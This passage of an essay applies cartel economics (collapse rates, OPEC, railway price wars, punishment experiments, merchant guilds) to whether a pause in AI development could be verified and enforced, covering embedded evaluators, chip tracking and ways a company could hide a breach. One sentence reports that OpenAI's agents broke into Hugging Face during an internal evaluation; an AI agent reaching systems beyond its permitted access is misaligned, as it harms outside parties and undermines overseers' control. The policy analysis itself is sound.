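These figures could be misleading, because the authorities never find some cartels. Some researchers have argued that undetected cartels probably last longer than detected ones. Levenstein and Suslow suspect the opposite, since a cartel that falls apart after a few months may never attract attention.

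Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, show that neither has to be true. Suppose every cartel has the same yearly chance *k* of collapsing and the same yearly chance *q* of being discovered while active. The average life of all cartels is 1/(*k* + *q* − *kq*) years. The authorities find the same share of cartels at every age, so the ones they catch have the same average life as the rest. Bias arises only if some cartels are more fragile or easier to find than others, and the average life of discovered cartels can then be either too long or too short.

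When Harrington and Wei allowed for such differences, they found only a modest bias. They estimate that a cartel has a 17% chance each year of collapsing or being discovered, which would give an average life of about six years. At that rate, 39% of cartels would last five years and 16% would last ten. They also point out that many studies wrongly assume authorities catch 15% of cartels each year. That figure comes from data on how often cartels end for any reason, so the chance of getting caught could be much lower.

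*Cartels Uncovered* (Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen, 2018) studies 193 Finnish manufacturing industries between 1951 and 1990, when cartels were legal and could enter themselves in a government register. At least 134 of the industries had a nationwide cartel at some point. The paper estimates that cartels, once formed, were likely to continue, and that nearly all Finnish manufacturing had them by the end of the 1980s. Members might have gone to court over a breach but very rarely did, so they mostly policed themselves. The estimate for industries without a known cartel depends on the statistical model, but the 134 recorded cases are enough to show that joint restraint was common.

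If an AI pause ended at the same rate as an average cartel, it would have about a 91% chance of lasting six months. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because a cartel's members sell much the same product for years and earn more money while they hold back. AI developers would instead give up sales to lower the risk of disaster, and one of them might hope to win the whole contest with a secret training run.

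### What ends them

The 2010 study by Levenstein and Suslow also records the main cause of each cartel's end.

| What ended the cartel | Number of cartels | Average life in years |
|---|---|---|
| An investigation that grew out of another cartel case | 13 | 8.8 |
| A customer's complaint | 7 | 4.0 |
| Other investigations, including those begun by whistleblowers | 29 | 8.2 |
| A member's request for amnesty | 17 | 10.3 |
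| Growth of outside producers | 7 | 6.4 |
| Cheating | 6 | 7.7 |
| Unknown | 2 | 4.5 |

Only six cartels ended mainly because of cheating. Many others continued for years despite it, and their members usually tolerated small breaches or punished them lightly. Levenstein and Suslow point out that this is hard to reconcile with most models, in which members either comply or lose the others' cooperation. It suggests that a minor violation need not end a pause. But a cartel can tolerate a few extra tonnes of a chemical more easily than AI companies could tolerate one secret training run that produced a much stronger model.

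The 17 requests for amnesty come closer to what the theory predicts, because a member that confesses chooses to end the cartel, and it has most reason to do so when the cartel is no longer profitable. The French company Rhône-Poulenc, already under indictment over a vitamins cartel, revealed another cartel in methionine, an animal-feed additive. That agreement had become nearly worthless because Monsanto had refused to join and was increasing its output. Rhône-Poulenc did not mention its cartel in methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the entire world market.

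Levenstein and Suslow also find support for the idea that impatient members defect first. In years when at least one member earned too little to cover its interest payments, a cartel was 3.4 times as likely to end without the authorities breaking it up (including when a member sought amnesty). General interest rates had no clear effect in these 81 cases. However, *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, their study of more than 500 American cartels prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, found that breakups were more likely when real interest rates were high. Both studies support the view that impatience makes cartels less stable, but they differ on whether general interest rates matter.

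The number of members, by contrast, made no clear difference to how soon a cartel broke up. This does not refute the model, because groups too large to cooperate may never have formed a cartel. The 81 cartels had 7.4 members on average, and many of the larger ones relied on a trade association.

Such an association is the nearest thing in these data to a coordinating body. Cartels that actively used one were 78% less likely in any year to break up of their own accord, but 2.5 times as likely to be ended by the authorities, perhaps because the association left records. A third of the cartels had a compensation scheme, in which members that sold more than their share usually bought goods from those that had sold less. These cartels were 86% less likely to break up of their own accord. Both breakup estimates are imprecise because they rest on only 32 such cases. The two arrangements may have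 helped members cooperate, but members that already trusted each other may also have found them easier to set up.

### OPEC

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) is the best-known attempt by producers to hold back output together. Its members' oil ministers meet and agree on production limits, which since 1982 have included quotas for individual countries. Each member has one vote and important decisions must be unanimous, so a country can refuse a quota it dislikes. It can also accept a quota and then ignore it. Texas once enforced its oil quotas by law, but OPEC has no court or police to make its members obey.

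It is hard to tell whether OPEC's members hold back because of OPEC. A country may meet its quota only because it could not have produced more, or because the quota matched what it already wanted to produce. In *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, Colgan (2014) ran four statistical tests of whether OPEC changed how much its members produced, and found little or no effect. He calls the belief that OPEC is a cartel a "rational myth".

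Other economists have found signs of restraint. The trade magazine Site Selection reports, in *Cause and Cartel Effect*, on a study of 13,248 oil fields from 1970 to 2014 by John Asker, Allan Collard-Wexler and Jan De Loecker. They conclude that OPEC shifted production towards more expensive fields, which should not happen if the countries with the cheapest oil produce all they profitably can. The two findings may be compatible, because one or two large producers could have held back in their own interest, which would move production elsewhere even if the quotas did not bind most members. In *Is OPEC a Paper Tiger?*, a commentary on Colgan's work, Levi notes that experts agree remarkably little on whether OPEC is effective.

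A common reply to such doubts is that Saudi Arabia disciplines the other members. It can produce oil cheaply and has often kept some capacity idle, so it can cut output to support the price or flood the market if others cheat. In the repeated-game condition, the threat of a flood lowers the payoff each other member can expect after cooperation collapses.

Saudi Arabia carried out something like that threat in 1986. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2015), the country had grown tired of sacrificing its own sales and more than doubled its production. Prices tumbled and stayed weak for the rest of the decade. The threat was real, but it had not been enough to make the other members share the burden beforehand. The episode also shows that a member bearing most of the cost can become the one that gives up.

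In November 2014, OPEC again decided not to cut production as prices fell. *The Death of OPEC?* (2017) describes this as a Saudi bet that American shale producers could not survive low prices. That time, the target was mainly producers outside OPEC, which its quotas could not bind.

OPEC is only a partial guide to what companies would do. Levenstein and Suslow leave it out of both their survey and their 2010 study because governments also want political influence and stable economies, so profit alone does not explain their choices. OPEC's method of discipline, flooding the market with cheap oil, would also be far more dangerous in AI. It cost the producers money, but a leading AI developer that punished a cheat by resuming training at full speed would bring back the danger the pause was meant to prevent.

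## How a coordinating body sees what members do

The threat of losing the others' cooperation deters a member only if the others are likely to detect a breach soon. False alarms must also be rare, since a member that expects punishment whatever it does has little reason to comply. The evidence has to convince the other members too, because if one member retaliates on a private suspicion, the rest may see its retaliation as the original breach.

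### Secret price cuts

George Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) treats detecting secret price cuts as the central problem of cartels. A member gains most from a price cut that its rivals don't know about, but the cut wins little business unless customers hear of it, and they may tell the rivals. A discount to one large buyer is therefore easier to hide than discounts to a thousand small ones. Rivals may also suspect a price cut when they lose more customers than chance would explain. Stigler expected collusion to work especially well against governments that open sealed bids in public, because every member can see what the others bid.

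An AI company that secretly trained a better model during a joint pause and sold it to millions of people would soon reveal its breach. It would run less risk of detection if it used the model only internally, to speed up its own research. A coordinating body that watched only the products on sale could miss that kind of breach for as long as the company held back the model.

### Punishing when nobody has cheated

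Edward Green and Robert Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) models a cartel whose members cannot see each other's output. They see only the market price, which falls both when a member secretly produces too much and when demand is weak. The members agree on a trigger price. If the price drops below it, they all produce at competitive levels for a fixed time, then return to restricting output.

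In the model's equilibrium no member cheats, so every price war follows a fall in demand. The members know this but still fight the price war, because cheating would become profitable if they let low prices go unpunished.

A simplified version shows how much the quality of the signal matters. Let *a* be the chance of a warning sign in a period when everyone complies, and *b* the chance when one member cheats. After a warning, everyone abandons restraint for *T* periods. As before, a member earns *C* under restraint, *D* by cheating and *P* when restraint has collapsed, and *d* is its discount factor. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

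*D* − *C* ≤ *d*(*b* − *a*)*K*, with *K* = (1 − *d*^*T*)(*C* − *P*) / [1 − *d* + *da*(1 − *d*^*T*)].

*K* is the amount that a punishment takes from a member's expected future earnings. This example uses the earlier figures of 10, 25 and 4, a discount factor of 0.95, and a 50% chance that cheating sets off a warning. If false alarms occur in 5% of periods, each punishment must last at least 11 periods to make members comply, and the members spend 35% of their time punishing each other although nobody has cheated. If false alarms occur in 1% of periods, 7 periods are enough and the share falls to about 7%. Above a false-alarm rate of about 10.5%, no punishment is long enough.

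During an AI pause, a sudden improvement in one company's products would be an unreliable sign of a breach. The company might have secretly trained a new model, or it might have found a better way to use an old one. If its rivals treated every such improvement as a breach, a false alarm could end the pause.

### The Joint Executive Committee

Economists have tested the Green and Porter model most closely on a railway cartel, the Joint Executive Committee. The railways that carried freight east from Chicago to the Atlantic coast formed it in 1879, eleven years before the Sherman Act outlawed such agreements in the United States. They agreed on each railway's share of the traffic, and each set its own rates. A central office under Albert Fink collected weekly accounts and let every member see the total amount shipped.

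A railway could see from these figures when it was losing traffic, but not why. Demand for rail transport was erratic, partly because ships on the Great Lakes took much of the grain whenever the ice cleared. A railway that fell short of its agreed share might have been unlucky, or a rival might have been giving shippers secret discounts.

*A Study of Cartel Stability* (Porter, 1983) examined 328 weeks of rail shipments of grain between 1880 and 1886. The published rate moved between 12.5 and 40 cents per hundred pounds. Porter estimated that, other conditions being equal, the rate was about 66% higher and shipments were about a third lower in cooperative weeks than in price wars. The worst price wars came in 1881, 1884 and 1885, and cooperation resumed after each of them.

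Glenn Ellison reanalysed the same data in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* (1994) and found that a price war was more likely to start after one railway had carried an unusually large share of the traffic. This supports the idea that members reacted to suspicious figures. He found little support for the rival theory that booms set off price wars. He also found signs that some railways may have been secretly cutting prices, which never happens in Green and Porter's equilibrium. The weekly accounts were evidently good enough for the railways to restore cooperation several times in six years, but too coarse to identify a culprit, so the whole group bore the punishment for each suspicion.

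### Self-reports, peer inspection and outside auditors

A coordinating body could get better evidence by looking inside its members, and the choice of inspector affects both what a member can hide and what confidential information might leak. Self-reports leak the least and can hide the most, because the member decides what goes into them. Even an honest self-report can be weak. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that dealt with AI research. It judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey whose sample was too small and whose questions were too coarse. METR could identify the poor reasoning because the report included it, but would have had more trouble detecting an omission.

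Rivals know where to look when they inspect each other, and they have strong reasons to be thorough. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, the two companies ran their own safety tests on each other's public models in 2025 and relaxed some safeguards for the tests. But neither company let the other examine its secret projects. A rival with that access would learn trade secrets and find out how far ahead or behind it was. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowing this makes teams take more risks.

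An outside auditor can examine several companies and tell each of them only whether the others are complying. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes companies' fears that evaluators would still take secrets to a rival, along with two possible precautions. Company staff could watch the evaluators work, and evaluators could be barred from working inside two companies at the same time. But the second precaution would keep any one person from comparing two companies' records, and such comparisons are one of the better ways to notice that something is wrong.

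Auditors may also depend on the companies they inspect. Anthropic chose Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

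Cryptography may reduce the leaks. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that tests proprietary models in cryptographically secure environments. These environments can protect both the model and the test questions, but somebody still has to check that the company has submitted all its models.

### Embedded evaluators

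Outsiders used to test mainly finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, much too early for a test of a finished model to have caught the problem. That September, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators and, according to the law firm Holland & Knight, compared them to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same "employee-like" access.

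Anthropic and OpenAI had both signed agreements by December 2026. The terms in the table come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and thezvi's blog review of the OpenAI agreements, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

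| Evaluator | Staff and time | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October 2026 | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One narrow review | Material for the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
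| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, with redactions whose effect Apollo may explain |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI also agreed that METR would look for misbehaviour in its largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and that Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, would help monitor training. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI accepted independent evaluations when they signed the White House accord, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. However, an independent evaluation can be done without placing anyone inside the company.

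The OpenAI agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve a team's members and choose which employees they may speak to. Thezvi reports that Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may disclose a refusal. He adds that the evaluators cannot read the company's Slack messages and that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

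A pause would need a check that can detect unauthorised training runs. METR's team at Anthropic comes closest, because its wide access to internal systems would probably let it notice a large run even without seeing the model's architecture. Transluce is in a weaker position. It could find a secretly trained model and still be unable to publish the result, because the model would be internal-only. Transluce's unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and OpenAI's rivals would have to trust that committee to act.

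GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Charnock and colleagues, recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate problems. With quarterly reports alone, a breach could go unreported for three months or more, so during a pause the evaluators would need the right to report a suspected breach immediately to someone outside the company.

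### Large training runs

A large training run is the easiest breach to detect from outside because it needs many chips in the same place or closely linked. A modern AI chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city uses. Satellite images, building permits, electricity supplies and chip purchases can already reveal a site of that size. Because a new data centre takes many months to build, they can give warning long before training starts.

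They are much less useful against a company that already has the chips. Most proposals for a pause would let companies keep serving customers, so their data centres would stay busy. Electricity use shows that the chips are working, but not whether they are serving customers or training a new model. Reinforcement learning is even harder to tell apart from ordinary use, because much of its computing also goes into generating outputs.

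Inspectors would therefore need records of the work itself. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check them. Chips would save occasional snapshots of the model they were training, the developer would keep a full record of each run, and inspectors would check that snapshots from a sample of chips matched the record. This method is still a proposal, but an embedded evaluator with access to the system that assigns work to chips could start now.

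The speed of detection would depend on who looks and how often. An evaluator who watched that system daily might spot a large run within days. If inspectors instead visited monthly and had an even chance of recognising a disguised run on each visit, they would need two visits on average. One run in eight would go unrecognised through three visits, long enough for a great deal of training.

### Hidden chips and guarantees in hardware

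A company could also train on chips that inspectors don't know about. It might stockpile them before the pause, buy smuggled ones or rent them through a front company. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes tracking chips from the factory onwards through an international register of chip plants, AI chips and data centres. National intelligence agencies would search for anything missing from the register.

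Each AI chip would also carry a "guarantee processor", a small tamper-resistant computer that could prove to outsiders what the chip had done or prevent it from breaking a rule. The processor could require an operating licence, and the authorities could refuse to renew the licences of missing chips, since a government that claimed to have lost chips might be hiding them. The processor could also shut the chip down if it was too far from an approved server. Companies already sell security modules with some of these features, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that commercial designs are secure enough for rival states to trust. They suggest that states could design the devices jointly, or that rival blocs could each supply a processor and the chip would lock if their outputs did not match.

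Inspectors would test a random sample of finished devices for tampering. If they test a share *p* and a cheat has altered *n* devices, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If inspectors test one device in a thousand, they have about a 10% chance of catching a cheat who has altered 100 devices, a 63% chance with 1,000 altered devices and a 99% chance with 5,000. Sampling therefore works well against secret training on a large scale but badly against the theft of a finished model, for which one compromised device might be enough.

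No register or licensing system of this kind exists for the world's AI chips, so the delay in detecting a missing chip would depend on how the system was designed. An inventory every six months would leave a stolen chip unnoticed for up to six months. A licence that expired monthly would stop the chip from working within a month, even if nobody had noticed the theft, provided the thief could not disable the lock.

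Aarne and Petrie argue that speed matters because of what a cheat can gain before the others respond. They model two blocs that value winning an AI race at 1.5 times the existing balance of power. They conclude that an agreement could hold even if the race carried only a 10% risk of catastrophe, provided the first bloc to cheat had at most a 75% chance of winning.

A rough calculation shows the effect of detection lag. It values the existing balance at 1, victory at 1.5, and both defeat and catastrophe at 0. With a 75% chance of winning, cheating has an expected value of 1.125 before the risk of catastrophe is included, so it is better than complying unless that risk is above 11%. If slow detection raised the cheat's chance of winning to 90%, the risk would have to exceed 26% to deter cheating. If fast detection cut the chance to 60%, cheating would be worse than complying even with no risk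 of catastrophe.

Aarne and Petrie think that chips which only report what they do would usually support a steadier agreement than chips which enforce the rules themselves. When a report reveals a breach, the other side can resume development immediately. If the other side's chips enforced the rules, it would first have to find a way to unlock them, while a cheat who had prepared in secret pulled ahead. Aarne and Petrie make an exception for a breach that could win the contest, or do catastrophic damage, before anyone could respond. In 2025 they thought this implausible if verification was nearly immediate, since the cheat might have only hours to act.

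### AI models that do AI research

A company could keep every promise about new training runs and still speed up its AI development by using its existing models for research. Outsiders see little of this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi observes that the acceleration at Anthropic appears in a November 2026 METR study only when unreleased internal models are counted.

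For that study, Anthropic gave METR internal data and let it interview employees from mid-August to late October. METR concluded that the company was improving its models around twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. So a method exists, but it is slow, since METR published on 5 November, nearly three months after the period it studied began. If progress has doubled in speed, a developer that cheats on a pause gains twice as much from the same lag as it would have a year earlier.

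The estimate is also too rough to prove a modest breach. METR puts the speed-up at between about 1.3 and 3 times. If companies had agreed to stay below 1.5 times, a central estimate of 2 would look like a violation, but a company could truthfully reply that the data were also consistent with 1.3. Like the railways, the other members would suspect a breach but be unable to prove it.

Anthropic's redactions make the evidence still harder to check. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts this but says that a full account would expose commercial secrets and show others how to go faster. The second problem applies to any pause, because detailed proof that one company had cheated could show the rest how to do the same. An auditor might have to share the details with a small group that all members trusted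 and publish only the verdict.

A limit on inputs would be easier to verify than a limit on speed. Companies could cap the number of chips that their research agents use, and evaluators could check the cap against their logs. But reading the logs could be difficult. Mother Jones reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

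### Research that needs few chips

A pause is hard to verify mainly because algorithmic research, the search for better ways to train and run models, leaves little to inspect. A few people can work out an idea and test it on a handful of chips. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued through a pause, the same chips could do the work of about 1.7 times as many after six months and 2.8 times as many after a year.

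One reply is that a better algorithm produces a better frontier model only when somebody uses it in a large training run, and inspectors can look for those. Researchers also have to test their ideas at increasing scale, because many that work on small models fail on large ones. This reply holds while the pause lasts, but the improvements accumulate, and everyone could apply them at once when it ends. They also weaken any fixed limit on computing power every month. Aarne and Petrie accept that technical thresholds are always imperfect and recommend that the parties monitor and renegotiate them.

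The other reply is that research needs people, and people can talk to evaluators. Suppose everyone who knows of a secret project has a 2% chance each month of reporting it, independently of the others. If 50 people know, the chance of a report within a month is 64%. If five know, it is 10%, and the project would stay secret for ten months on average. Companies can lower these chances by making employees afraid to speak. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026, ostensibly over how they had shared information in an outside collaboration, and thezvi thinks this may discourage others.

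AI research agents weaken this second reply, because five people with thousands of agents may be able to do work that once took 50 researchers. But thousands of agents need far more chips than five people working without them, and they leave records of what they did. As companies hand more of their research to AI, inspectors will have fewer potential informants but more computing use to check.

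## Who punishes a member that breaks the rules

Detecting a breach deters nobody unless someone punishes it, and the punisher usually loses something by doing so. Suppose one of five AI companies breaks a pause while renting computing power from another of the five. The supplier could punish it by cancelling the contract, at a cost of 3 in lost business. That would discourage later breaches, which is worth 1 to each of the four companies that complied. The total benefit of 4 exceeds the cost, but the supplier would end up 2 worse off, so it does nothing. If the four shared the cost, each would pay 0.75 for a benefit of 1, but each would still prefer that the other three paid.

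Like holding back, punishment therefore contributes to the common good, and members can withhold it. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem. A threat to abandon restraint avoids it, because each member gains by going ahead once it expects the others to do so. But carrying out that threat also hurts members that kept the rules. In the earlier example with a 5% rate of false alarms, each member loses an average of 2.1 per period as a result.

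Fining only the offender could deter cheating at a lower cost. Cheating gains a member 15 and raises its chance of being fined from 5% to 50%, so the fine must be at least 15/0.45, or about 33. The group as a whole loses nothing if the other members receive the money. But 33 is more than three times what a member earns in a period, and somebody has to prove who cheated and make that member pay.

### Paying the punisher in advance

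Members can solve part of this problem by hiring a punisher before anyone breaks a rule. Each member pays dues to a coordinating body, which investigates breaches and imposes penalties. When a breach occurs, the members have already paid for enforcement, so none of them has to volunteer to punish the offender.

A central punisher also prevents feuds. When members punish each other, an offender can retaliate, and some people punish those who contributed more than they did. In experiments by Ernst Fehr and a colleague, punishment of higher contributors almost disappeared when judges made the decisions. *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment* reports a similar result when information about contributions was unreliable. However, having a single punisher did not increase cooperation in that study, so a central body still needs good evidence.

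A central body that punishes members costs money even in years when everyone complies, and it may abuse its power. *Punishment*, a research review, describes Inuit shamans who judged disputes involving women and often ordered the woman to have sex with them. It also reports an experiment in Liberia in which punishment by leaders increased cooperation only if the leaders received a flat fee and gained nothing from punishing.

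Dues also bring back the free-rider problem, since a member may follow every other rule but refuse to pay. The body therefore has to treat non-payment as a breach.

### Do people choose to live with punishment?

Most experiments on this question use a public goods game. Each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among the players. The group earns most if everyone contributes everything, but each player earns more by keeping the money.

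Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published an experiment in 2006 in which 84 people, in seven groups of 12, played 30 rounds. Before each round, every player chose between a community with sanctions and one without. In the community with sanctions, a player could spend one token either to take three from another player or to give another player one. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) reports that only 37% chose the community with sanctions at first, and that they earned less than the others because they punished heavily. By the last round, 93% had chosen it, and they contributed an average of 19.4 of their 20 tokens.

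From the fifth round on, high contributors in the community with sanctions earned more than free-riders in the one without. That explains why people moved to the community with sanctions, but not why 63% of them began punishing as soon as they arrived, when they could have left the expense to others. The expense soon became small, though, because once nearly everyone contributed, players who punished earned under 2% less than those who contributed as much but didn't punish.

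Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. The results from five laboratories met all the criteria the team had set in advance. In Oxford, only 64% of players ended up in the community with sanctions, and in Oxford and Warsaw, players in that community did not earn significantly more than those in the other one. The main result seems robust, at least in Europe, and suggests that the second-order problem is less severe than the theory implies. But the players punished each other directly, so the experiment provides little evidence about central bodies. Players could also spend one token to take away three and remain anonymous to the person they punished, and an AI company that punished a rival would rarely have either advantage.

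### Individual punishment against a common fund

Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, let people choose between punishing offenders themselves and paying for a "police". Players in groups of five could each put €0.50 into a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 3.1. A player could pay another €0.50 towards the police before seeing what the others had contributed, and each payment took €1 from every player who had not contributed. Alternatively, a player could wait until the contributions were known and pay €0.50 to take €1 from one person, repeating this for each person they wanted to punish.

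The main test used eight groups, and its final game lasted 25 rounds. For the first ten, players who contributed to the pool but did not pay for punishment went unpunished, and the groups rarely used either the police or individual punishment. From round 11, these players faced the same fines as those who contributed nothing. In the last ten rounds, a majority of the group paid for the police 87.5% of the time, and individual punishment almost disappeared. The number of players who refused to contribute to the pool also fell.

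The players earned considerably less after the change. If everyone contributed and nobody spent money on punishment, each player would earn €1.05 a round. When everyone also pays for the police, that falls to €0.55, not much more than the €0.40 a player could get by sitting the round out. A player who stopped paying alone would be fined, so the groups kept this stable but wasteful arrangement. Traulsen and colleagues chose these costs partly to see whether people would prefer stability to higher earnings, and a real agency could cost much less relative to what it protects. The police were also a rule in a computer program, so they could not take bribes or make mistakes.

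Groups may find it easier to leave punishment to members who are willing to do it. In *Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016), players could give others their power to punish. People who cooperated but did not want to punish gave their power to people who did want to, and these groups sustained cooperation where ordinary individual punishment failed.

### Founding a body that can punish

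In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009), players first had to create the organisation. In each of 20 rounds, four players received 20 points each and said whether they were willing to join. Members had to contribute everything to a shared pool. The organisation formed only if all the willing players then confirmed their choice, and it cost its members 2 points in total. Anyone who had stayed out could contribute nothing and still share in the pool.

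In one version, every point contributed returned 0.4 points to each player. Three members would earn 0.4 × 60 − 2/3 = 23.3 each, more than the 20 they would get if nobody contributed. The player who stayed out would get 20 + 24 = 44. The table shows these earnings, which assume that outsiders contribute nothing, and the share of proposals that players approved.

| Willing players | Each member would earn | Each outsider would earn | Proposals approved |
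|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.0 | 36 | 3% |
| 3 | 23.3 | 44 | 23% |
| 4 | 31.5 | none left out | 69% |

Most groups of three turned down a gain of 3.3 points each, probably because they resented the fourth player, who would profit most. When each point returned 0.65 to every player, groups approved an organisation 37% of the time with three willing players and 91% with all four. Groups founded an organisation in 43% of all rounds in the first version and 61% in the second, and did so more often as they gained experience.

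The computer made members contribute, so the main experiment tested whether people would set up such a body but not how hard it would be to run. In an extra test, members could refuse to contribute, but they faced a penalty for refusing. They learned more slowly, but the results were otherwise similar.

These players were ordinary volunteers, some cooperative and some selfish. In *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, Eriksson and Strimling (2012) sorted people by how they had behaved in an earlier game and put the uncooperative ones together. Those groups generally obeyed strict rules when the experimenters imposed high punishments, but did not reach high cooperation when they had to vote on the rules themselves. An industry in which every company is inclined to cheat may therefore need someone else to set the penalties.

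### Who should hold the power

The strongest evidence on how to choose a punisher comes from *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*, a 2011 field experiment by Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman. They had 1,543 Ugandan farmers play a public goods game. The farmers belonged to producer cooperatives, which sell their members' crops together and suffer when members sell elsewhere. Some groups had no punishment, while others had a single monitor who could fine players. Some of these groups elected their monitor, and the rest had one picked by lottery.

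Farmers contributed more when there was a monitor, and more under an elected monitor than under one chosen by lot. Because the researchers assigned the selection method at random, the election must have caused the difference, perhaps because farmers saw an elected monitor's authority as more legitimate or because they picked better monitors. Either way, a new coordinating body would benefit from electing its monitor. But the experiment did not include groups whose members fined each other, so it can't show that central punishment works better than individual punishment.

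*Strike one hundred to educate one* cites a meta-analysis which found peer punishment more effective than punishment by a central authority. It adds that central punishment is the more effective of the two when group members elect the authority. So centralising punishment does not guarantee more cooperation, and a central body that its members did not choose may do worse than having none. The farmers also risked small sums against people they knew, whereas an AI company that lost a vote might have billions at stake.

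### The merchant guild

A medieval ruler who let foreign merchants trade in his city could later rob them or leave them unprotected. The merchants could rarely use force so far from home, but they could organise a boycott of the city, which was expensive for each of them. *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, 1994) explains why this threat worked only if a guild could also punish its own members.

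Suppose a city earns 20*m* − 0.1*m*² a year from *m* merchants, after the cost of protecting them. Its income peaks at 1,000 a year with 100 merchants, but the hundredth merchant adds only 0.1. At an interest rate of 5%, losing an amount every year forever is equivalent to losing twenty times that amount today. Losing the hundredth merchant permanently costs the city only 2, so it gains by robbing him of goods worth 50.

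A complete embargo by all 100 merchants would cost the city 20,000, far more than it could make by robbing them all. But the embargo also makes each merchant more valuable to the city. The first to return would bring in 19.9 a year, worth about 400 in all, so the city would gain by treating him honestly. He knows this, so he has good reason to go back. The city could win back 88 merchants before it became profitable to rob one of them again. It would then earn only 14 a year less than before the embargo, a loss worth 288. If the city expected merchants to return like this, it could rob six of them of 300 in total and still make a profit.

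The guild therefore needed something to take away from a merchant who broke the embargo. Greif's later book chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, points to the exclusive trading rights that many guilds held in their home towns. A merchant who lost these rights lost a steady income. Flemish regulations of 1240 barred anyone who ignored the guild's decisions from selling or lodging with the other merchants. They also set a fine of five shillings for anyone who broke this ban, including merchants who kept dealing with the offender.

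The German merchants in Bruges lacked such power at first. Their local office included only the merchants who were in the city at the time, and it could not punish them in their home towns. In 1280 they joined most other foreign traders in moving their business to Aardenburg, and Bruges agreed to better terms after two years. The city then respected the rights of the Italians and Spaniards but ignored its agreement with the Germans.

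By 1358 the German towns had organised themselves as the Hansa, and its assembly had controlled the Bruges office since 1356. The Hansa declared a new embargo in 1358 over losses its merchants had suffered in Flanders during the war between England and France. Any town or merchant that broke the embargo faced permanent exclusion. Cologne, a Hansa town, refused the trading privileges that Bruges offered it, but outsiders such as Kampen accepted theirs. Bruges came to terms with the Hansa in 1360.

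von der Fehr and Harbord (2018), in *On the Enforcement of Trade Embargoes by the Merchant Guilds*, doubt that the threat of exclusion did much. The Hansa almost never used it, and when the other German towns expelled Bremen in 1284 for refusing to join an embargo on Norway, Bremen's merchants traded successfully outside the Hansa for 74 years. They argue that demands for compensation kept merchants in line. A city that wanted the guild back had to compensate the merchants it had wronged. In their model, this gives the city a reason to cheat anyone who breaks the embargo and settle with the guild as soon as it can. Merchants who expect this stay away without any threat from their guild.

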